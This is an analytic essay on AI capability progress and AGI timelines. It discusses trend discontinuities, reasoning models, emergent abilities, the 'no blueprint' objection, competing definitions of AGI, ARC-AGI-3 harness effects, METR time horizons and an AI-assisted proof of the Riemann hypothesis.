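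The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual improvement can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to make the crossing. By the time one had that range, planes had been getting faster for 16 years, and the record speed for a crossing quadrupled at once.

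Grace noticed that jumps often come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends contained a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest working temperature of superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She called this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a warning that faster progress may follow.

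The results also depend on the curve the researchers expected a trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. But it was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which fits those sizes better and reaches infinity in the late 1860s. Ship sizes did not keep following that curve, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

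Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out.

The study is weaker evidence for gradual AI than it seems. If an ability doubles every four months, a jump of ten years' progress is thirty doublings, or roughly a billionfold improvement. A jump of one year's progress would be an eightfold improvement, which might put one company far ahead, but the study would not count it. A cutoff in years works better for technologies that improve more slowly, such as bridges and ships.

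### The transformer and reasoning models

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is probably the best candidate for a single decisive idea in recent AI. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier language networks usually read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer uses a method called attention to relate each word directly to other words in the passage. During training it can process all the words at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Translation programs had combined attention with word-by-word reading since 2014, and the new idea in 2017 was to drop the word-by-word reading.

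In 2017, the transformer scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, a little over 2 points above the previous best. That gain was too modest to show how important the transformer would become. Its larger effect came later, because it made training on vast amounts of text practical. Language AI progressed faster afterwards, but companies also multiplied their spending on chips and data, so it is hard to say how much of the speed-up the transformer caused.

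Reasoning models had a much clearer effect. Beginning with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, tested whether progress sped up. The researchers fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures of ability. To avoid favoring curves that only matched past data, they fitted each curve to early data, checked its predictions for roughly the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

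Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's general capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task that AI completes half the time). Across these three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models' line started higher, which indicates a one-off jump, and rose about two to three times as fast.

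The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their training on that kind of task. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. A more serious limitation is that the three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

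This is good evidence for a breakthrough in the sense of a faster rate, but much weaker evidence for a single insight, because developers made several changes within a few months. They did more reinforcement learning, let models use more computation for each answer, and had them write out their reasoning. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes. Several rivals had their own reasoning models within about half a year, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to one project getting far ahead. Epoch AI also could not determine the growth rate, because several upward-bending curves also predicted well on each measure. The data fit a steady, faster trend but don't rule out continuing acceleration.

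The next apparent break, in spring 2026, was harder to interpret. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two on the company's index, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspected that Anthropic's index contained more programming and agent tasks. He considered four possible explanations for the faster progress: the result was a fluke; Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computation, which it could not keep increasing at that pace; the model had learned general skills that make ever longer tasks manageable; or AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible but could not rule out the others, because one data point cannot distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic across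 more than one model, but the cause is still unclear.

### When a score hides gradual progress

For a time, many researchers thought language models acquired some abilities suddenly as they grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On simple arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply only at about 13 billion parameters. If such jumps were real, a developer might cross a decisive threshold without warning, just by building a bigger model.

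Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the effect. For a sum with a ten-digit answer, a test might give a point only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, would then earn the point about once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate would be 11% at 80% accuracy per digit, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long while and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

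Later work partly restored the original claim. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Scoring therefore explains many of the sudden rises but not all of them. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in the same year that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

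All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. An engineer who needs a ten-digit answer has little use for one with only nine correct digits. The choice of score matters for studying how a skill developed, but the skill's usefulness can still rise suddenly even if the skill itself grew smoothly.

### What small steps do to the argument

The evidence counts against step 1 as people usually state it. AI has had important ideas and at least one lasting change in its rate of progress, but no single insight has yet put one project far ahead of all the others. A future insight still could, and the human brain is a precedent that gives us reason not to rule this out.

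The scenario can hold without step 1, because a threshold can matter even if developers reach it gradually. Consider an AI agent that must complete 100 steps in a row, where a mistake at any step ruins the project. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes about 37% of its projects. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90%. A company might go from 37% to 90% through dozens of routine improvements and no longer need a person to supervise the work. A commenter on Hanson's post made a similar point about the first nuclear bomb, which needed many small improvements, none of which would have produced any explosive yield on its own.

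The feedback in step 3 could also build up this way. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes early AIs that speed up research a little, later ones that help more, and finally nearly autonomous ones that do most of the work. The last stages would take much less time than the first.

A gradual approach makes step 2 easier to believe, since it requires continued ordinary progress, not an unknown discovery. It would also give researchers more chances to catch errors, and rivals would probably stay close enough to prevent one company from taking over. But a government that waited for an unmistakable breakthrough might wait too long, because each new system would look only slightly more capable than the one people had already accepted.

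## The claim that no blueprint for AGI exists

Step 2 of the argument is that somebody will make the decisive breakthrough. Sceptics often object that nobody has a blueprint for AGI, meaning a known method that should produce it if followed. People use this objection to make four claims: that researchers have no agreed specification of the goal, no scientific theory of intelligence, no method known to work, or no agreed list of missing parts. All four are at least partly true in late 2026, but some matter much more than others.

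### What researchers lack

AGI has no agreed specification. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow AGI, defines it as matching the median person's performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, define it as doing most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the RAND report and people checked it, so its summaries deserve some caution. It discusses a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that alone hardly seems enough to explain the 69-year gap.

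Still, a company can choose its own target and build toward it despite disagreement about the goal. People can argue afterwards about whether the result counts as AGI.

The lack of a theory is more serious. Researchers do have scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls smoothly as computation increases. If every tenfold increase in computation cut the error by 11%, six such increases, a millionfold in total, would halve it, and a developer could plan for that years ahead. But the scaling laws don't explain why the error falls or predict what the model will be able to do. A theory isn't always necessary, since people brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. But without a theory, the only way to find out whether a method produces AGI is to try it.

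The claim that no method is known to work will remain true almost until the day one succeeds. It is already false for people who think AGI has arrived, such as Jensen Huang. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has good reason to expect a particular method to work, and experts disagree about that. Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists", who expect larger versions of present systems, together with AI-assisted research, to reach AGI by the early 2030s. They also describe "paradigm shift advocates", who think neural networks are a sound foundation but need substantial new ideas. *From AGI to ASI* says it is unclear whether today's approach is sufficient or can be extended far enough.

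Researchers have never agreed on which parts are missing either. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, in a survey that reappeared online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Respondents could choose several, but even the most popular approach, cognitive science, was chosen by only 47.9%. Neural networks were chosen by 39.6%, faster hardware by 37.3% and large datasets by 35.5%, and developers built the leading systems of the next decade mainly from these three. So the field can advance quickly while its experts disagree about what it needs, and a list they agreed on might well have directed research toward the wrong approaches.

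### The AAAI survey

The figure most often quoted to support the objection comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth of all participants were students.

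Participants also chose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions fell in that range, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the figure to all 475 participants and narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models.

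The question was about scaling up, so someone who expected AGI within five years, but thought it would take two modest new ideas, could also have answered "unlikely". The result is good evidence that many researchers, mostly academics, did not believe in early 2025 that scaling alone would produce AGI, but it isn't evidence that they thought AGI was far away.

Reasoning models were only months old at the time, and developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. Whether that counts as scaling up a current approach is debatable. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defined "current methods" as known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas", and acknowledged that this was imprecise. Transformers and reinforcement learning both existed in 2019, so today's reasoning agents arguably use methods that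 were current then. A sceptic could equally say that combining them was a new idea, in which case the 76% were right.

In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. IBM's *Beyond big models* reports a similar view from Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study and thinks that AGI, if it ever comes, will combine neural networks with structured reasoning. Neural networks have since gone further in mathematics than these views would suggest. But agents often run programs or proof checkers as they work, so one could also describe them as the combination Rossi had in mind.

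### LeCun and Sutskever

Yann LeCun has given one of the most detailed versions of the objection. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his 2022 position, a language model that produces text one piece at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because it has no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. He proposes a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns by watching and predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. For example, a system watching a video of a glass sliding off a table cannot realistically predict every pixel of the splash, but it can predict that the glass will fall and probably break, which is also more useful for deciding what to do. In September 2026 LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. His alternative has not produced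 AGI either, so it remains a research direction rather than a blueprint.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry a different weight because he helped develop the methods he now thinks are insufficient. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described superintelligent AI as something "we don't know how to build" and expected present methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

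Sutskever thinks the missing part is generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Sutskever believes that people generalise well because of some general learning principle. Evolution might have prepared us for seeing and walking, but we also learn mathematics and computer code from few examples, and our ancestors had no use for those.

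When Patel asked how a machine could do the same, Sutskever said he had opinions but circumstances made them hard to discuss. He may have a good idea, but outsiders can't check an undisclosed method. His company has also raised $3 billion partly on the promise of a different technical approach, which gives him a commercial reason to think rivals lack something.

### An attempted proof of impossibility

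In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further and claimed to have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is "intrinsically computationally intractable". This means the necessary computation grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it.

The proof starts with an engineer who works under ideal conditions. She can draw samples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She needs a learning machine that turns these samples into a program. The program must stay within a set length and choose suitable behaviour somewhat more often than guessing would.

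The proof then uses a puzzle that earlier work had shown to be intractable. The solver receives strings of zeros and ones, each with a yes-or-no label. Either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver has to find out which. If the engineer's learning machine existed, the solver could give it the puzzle's samples and check whether the resulting program beat guessing. That would solve the puzzle efficiently, which is impossible, so the machine cannot exist.

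Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in that last step. The puzzle's labels can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including a deliberately scrambled one. For example, a short program can produce a good cipher's output, but nobody can reconstruct the program from samples in a reasonable time. Human behaviour has far more structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A machine might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle, so the puzzle's difficulty does not prove that such a machine is impossible.

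To show that the proof contained an error, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour in it with the labels of ImageNet, the photo collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. The argument still works after this change, so it would imply that their success was impossible. It would even rule out a program that learns to tell dark images from bright ones.

A defender of the proof might reply that human behaviour does include arbitrary patterns, because a person can carry out almost any procedure. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have small working memories and use pen and paper for complicated procedures, which leaves intermediate steps that a machine could learn from. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that this kind of data is hard to learn, even for a system whose design suits it. His objection seems decisive against the published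 proof, but he does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, so the mathematical question remains open.

### The usual list of missing abilities

Most lists of what AI systems lack share several items. Citing the AAAI report, The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory for past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Other authors add data efficiency and reliability. Progress on these since early 2025 has been very uneven.

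Planning has probably improved the most, so repeating the 2025 complaint about it now requires newer evidence. METR measured a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, shortly before AAAI published its survey. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Most of these tasks are self-contained and have a clear goal, so the results are weaker evidence about projects that require revising the goal over several years.

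Reliability is harder to judge from these figures, because a time horizon usually refers to a 50% success rate. Suppose an agent has the same risk of a ruinous mistake in every hour of work and completes half of its 16-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. This is a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes. Sutskever described to Patel a failure in which a model introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

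Continual learning means that a system keeps learning as it works, as an employee does in a new job. A language model can use instructions and examples in the text it receives, but they don't change its parameters, so it loses what it learned when that text is gone. Developers work around this by having agents keep written notes. As far as companies have disclosed, leading models in late 2026 still acquire lasting skills mainly in separate training runs. Sutskever considers continual learning one of the main differences between people and models, and pictures a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

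A system's data efficiency depends on how many examples it needs to learn a task. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) still described learning from limited data as an open challenge in March, because language models need vast amounts of data to match people on individual tasks. Developers can make up for this in areas like programming, where software generates practice problems and checks the answers, but not easily for a rare disease or a negotiation.

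LeCun's complaint about the physical world is still largely valid. But Sutskever has questioned how much LeCun's comparison with teenage drivers shows about learning, since evolution gave people excellent vision and a five-year-old can already recognise cars well enough to drive. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI is more hopeful than the survey's headline figure. It says nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but suggests that researchers may have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" and reports no intrinsic obstacles so far.

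Nobody knows whether the list is complete. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, would add the ability to formulate problems, because people currently do most of the work by giving models well-structured problems. The list may also be too long. Sutskever suspects that poor generalisation causes several of the other weaknesses, in which case one discovery could remove many items. Ordinary progress may reduce some of the weaknesses, as it has with planning.

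### Whether anyone needs a blueprint

Supporters of scaling think they already have something nearly as good as a blueprint, because developers can keep adding tasks and computation to reinforcement learning without a theory of intelligence. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of cooperating AI agents, quotes a 2022 statement from DeepMind that scaling data, computation and parameters can produce an agent capable of many tasks. The paper accepts that scaling works but argues that the gains from enlarging a single model are shrinking.

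Sutskever's more specific objection is that developers build training tasks that resemble the public tests because they want impressive scores when they release a model. If the model also generalises poorly, its scores will rise faster than its usefulness. A supporter could answer that generalisation matters less if developers can train models directly on most kinds of valuable work. This may be feasible for accounting software and much of engineering, but it is harder to see how it would work for a job whose results take ten years to appear.

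Evolution is the best evidence that intelligence can arise without a blueprint. It produced human minds through random variation and selection, with no plan or theory. Developers can search much less blindly, since they can copy what works and measure progress directly. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to work with, so its success doesn't show that a company could afford to search without a plan. Our own existence is also poor evidence of how often evolution produces intelligence, because only a planet where it did would have anyone to ask the question.

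A more recent idea is to automate AI research and let the automated researchers look for the missing parts. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. It also said it already had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Under this plan, people would need to work out how to build a good AI researcher instead of how to build AGI. That may be easier because much of AI research is programming.

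Roitblat's argument applies to this plan too. If present systems depend on people to structure problems for them, they may be least useful for problems that nobody has yet structured, such as what AI is missing. The plan could still work if testing an idea takes little compute, because a system could then try thousands of mostly mediocre ideas and keep the few good ones. Sutskever points out that AlexNet needed only two graphics chips, and that no single experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. But as Patel objected, the transformer became standard only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales. A small experiment may not reveal which of fifty promising ideas is the next transformer. OpenAI's date is also a target, and OpenAI could miss it for the same reasons that make the rest of this question uncertain.

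### Why "no blueprint" does not mean "far away"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to say this, because the experiments of the time used much more energy than they released and nobody had a better method.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. Soon afterwards he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work, and he searched for years without finding one. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, and on 2 December 1942 a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction. No blueprint for a reactor had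 existed in 1937, only five years earlier.

By contrast, no fusion power plant supplies electricity in late 2026, although the principle has been known for almost ninety years. By the end of the 1930s physicists had worked out how the Sun gets its energy by fusing hydrogen, and in 1952 the United States set off a bomb that used fusion. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within two decades. In 2022 an experiment in California released more fusion energy than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the facility drew about a hundred times that output from the grid.

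Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, and the 76% in the AAAI survey may be right about the methods they know. A missing idea can arrive suddenly, as with fission, and a well-understood principle can remain impractical for generations, as with fusion. AI is like fission in that one discovery might make much existing equipment far more useful. It is like fusion in that there might be a long series of engineering problems, though AI developers can run many experiments in days or weeks, while fusion researchers may wait decades for a large new machine. Two chosen examples can't show how often either pattern occurs, but they do show that something nobody knows how to build isn't necessarily a long way off.

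Without a blueprint, both early and late dates for AGI remain possible. If engineers have a plan that takes ten years to carry out, the chance of success within five years is close to zero. If they have no plan, but each year there is a 5% chance that somebody finds the missing idea, the chance of finding it within five years is 23%, and the chance of still waiting after fifty is 8%. In practice, nobody knows the yearly chance. Someone who thought 1% and 20% equally likely should assign a 36% chance to a discovery within five years and a 30% chance to a wait of more than fifty. Building the system would then take additional time.

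The sceptics' own forecasts fit this. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer. Sutskever told Patel that an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Neither explained how he arrived at his range. Sarma and colleagues cite some evidence, from a limited set of predictions, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked.

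The objection counts against some early forecasts. If something important is missing, anyone who expects AGI in 2028 only because scaling should be enough ought to choose a later date or a much wider range. The long history of failed attempts also suggests that the missing ideas are hard to find. But earlier researchers had far fewer resources. Cyc, the project to enter knowledge by hand, received about $500 million over a decade, while Sarma and colleagues put the big technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year. Much of that pays for running products rather than finding new ideas, so the search has not intensified by the same factor. Still, the low rate of past discovery is an unreliable guide to the rate now.

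## How far current systems are from general intelligence

How far AI is from general intelligence depends heavily on the definition. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, works out the rules of unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than most people need. But it can't nurse a patient, and there is little evidence on whether it could learn a job over several months as a new employee does. A supporter of one definition could call Astra AGI today, while under another it would fall short even if it outperformed professionals in every office occupation except one.

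### Five definitions, one system

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If physical work counts, Astra almost certainly fails, because a large share of the world's wages goes to people who build, cook, drive or care for others. If only work at a computer counts, the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI's test GDPval compares models with professionals on assignments from 44 occupations, but each assignment is self-contained, such as drafting a legal brief. A model could do very well on GDPval and still be unable to hold any of the 44 jobs. A lawyer, for example, also has to find out what the client wants, notice when the facts change and look after the case for a year.

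*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale for general intelligence in place of a single threshold. It defines a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Such a system is "emerging" (level 1) if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "competent" (level 2) if it reaches the median of skilled adults, "expert" (level 3) at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" (level 4) at the 99th, and "superhuman" (level 5) if it outperforms everyone. Its level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise it. The paper placed ChatGPT at level 1.

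Astra is arguably at level 2, but proving it would take a lot of testing. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill being tested, so the comparison group for translation is people who can translate. Many AI tests instead compare systems with the general public or a fixed answer key. To place Astra properly, researchers would need to know its percentile among skilled people on most kinds of non-physical work, but they have good comparisons for only a small part of that work.

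*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, assesses whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It starts from a theory that psychologists built on decades of human test results and divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

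Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so extra skill in one can't make up for a lack of another. A system that scored zero for storing memories could never exceed 90, however good it was at everything else. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so its successor would gain nothing by proving a famous open problem. Astra probably scores higher than GPT-5 on reasoning, but someone would have to run all ten sets of tests to give it a total. The equal weights are also a choice, and they may understate the importance of memory, since an employee who scored 90 but remembered nothing from last week's meetings would probably lose the job.

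François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of tests, thinks all of this measures the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. In this sense, someone who plays decent chess after ten games is more intelligent than someone who needs ten thousand. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can increase it with more training data. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, uses this idea to define AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

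The fifth definition comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human worker. The word "every" makes this very demanding, because if Astra met the standard for accountants, programmers and three hundred other occupations but failed for hospital managers, it would not qualify. Nobody has come close to testing Astra across that many occupations. A footnote in the institute's own summary defines AGI differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version demands more skill but less breadth, so a system could meet one definition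 and fail the other.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Chollet's definition has the most direct test, ARC-AGI-3, which is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games assume only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The test rewards efficiency as well as success, so a player who wins by trying everything scores badly.

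When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. In September Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the "provider adapter", uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

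The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize varied how much reasoning Astra did before each answer, from none to the maximum. With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out is 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. Oddly, on the standard harness Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% with a little. This may be because a model that reasons in hidden text loses that reasoning after each move, while a model that can't do so writes more in its notes.

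It isn't obvious which score is fairer. A person tested under the standard conditions would forget everything after each move except what was in a notebook. ARC Prize's human participants had no notebook but had ordinary memories, so the adapter arguably comes closer to their situation. OpenAI had made a similar argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model got past the first level of one game on the official harness, while Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

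ARC Prize answers that the standard harness treats every company's model alike, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it too. That is reasonable for comparing models, but the adapter score seems more informative for comparing Astra with people, even though it measures the model and OpenAI's memory software together. The gap between the two scores suggests that much of what looked like weak reasoning in these games was weak memory, which may be easier to fix.

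The two scores also caused confusion. A widely repeated comparison, which TNW also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW later noted that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score. The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claims that its harness raised a different model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the team's claim about its own product holds up, good memory software can close most of the gap for more than one model.

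Astra's efficiency was the bigger surprise. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. Instead, it found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once the model has learned how a game works.

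This is strong evidence on Chollet's definition, but it covers only part of what he asks for. The test counts practice inside the game but not what the model learned beforehand. Outsiders don't know how many similar puzzles Astra saw in training, so they can't tell how much of its speed comes from learning quickly and how much from prior practice. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted. The same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts, so Astra would probably exceed the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost in these games.

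### Long tasks, reliable work and research

Astra's results come from short games. The best-known measure for longer work is METR's time horizon, which was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview at 50% success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it was 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success, less than a fifth as long.

If the model's risk of a ruinous mistake were the same in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about five hours. The measured figure is shorter, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. The model fails some tasks that would take a person an hour or two and completes others that would take two days. This makes it awkward to use, because a manager who gives it a hundred three-hour tasks can expect about twenty failures but doesn't know which twenty, so someone has to check all of them.

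How much an agent's failures matter depends on how easily its work can be checked. A programmer with good automatic tests can let an agent fail half the time and keep what works, but a pharmacist can't do that with prescriptions. METR's tasks come mostly from software, where progress has been fastest, so the figures may not apply to other professions.

The unevenness is especially clear in AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two AI papers that were still unpublished, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers judged the two results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

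Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, and people may harshly judge an attempt to replace their own work. Both models are also older than Astra. Still, the pattern is plausible. Writing code and running experiments give constant feedback, because the program crashes or the score improves, but deciding whether an experiment answers an interesting question gives hardly any. An AI that is excellent at the first kind of work and poor at the second can look close to general intelligence or far from it, depending on which one a test measures.

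### The mathematics of late 2026

Mathematical proofs can be checked even more strictly than programs can be tested, and AI's most striking results of 2026 were in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, and this limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, errors stay about this small in proportion however far one counts.

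Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, which matters because a flawless proof of a subtly wrong statement would be worthless. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separate checking programs, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. They checked an exported copy that could not run any code, which ruled out hidden instructions that might have fooled them.

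On 22 November, a public log kept by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland showed that a repeat check of the whole proof by Lean's own software was still running, according to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but none of the completed checks had found a fault. The log also covers a broader result that the joint statement leaves out, the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions named after the mathematician Dirichlet. Alpöge expects the method to prove a still wider version but has not yet proved it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

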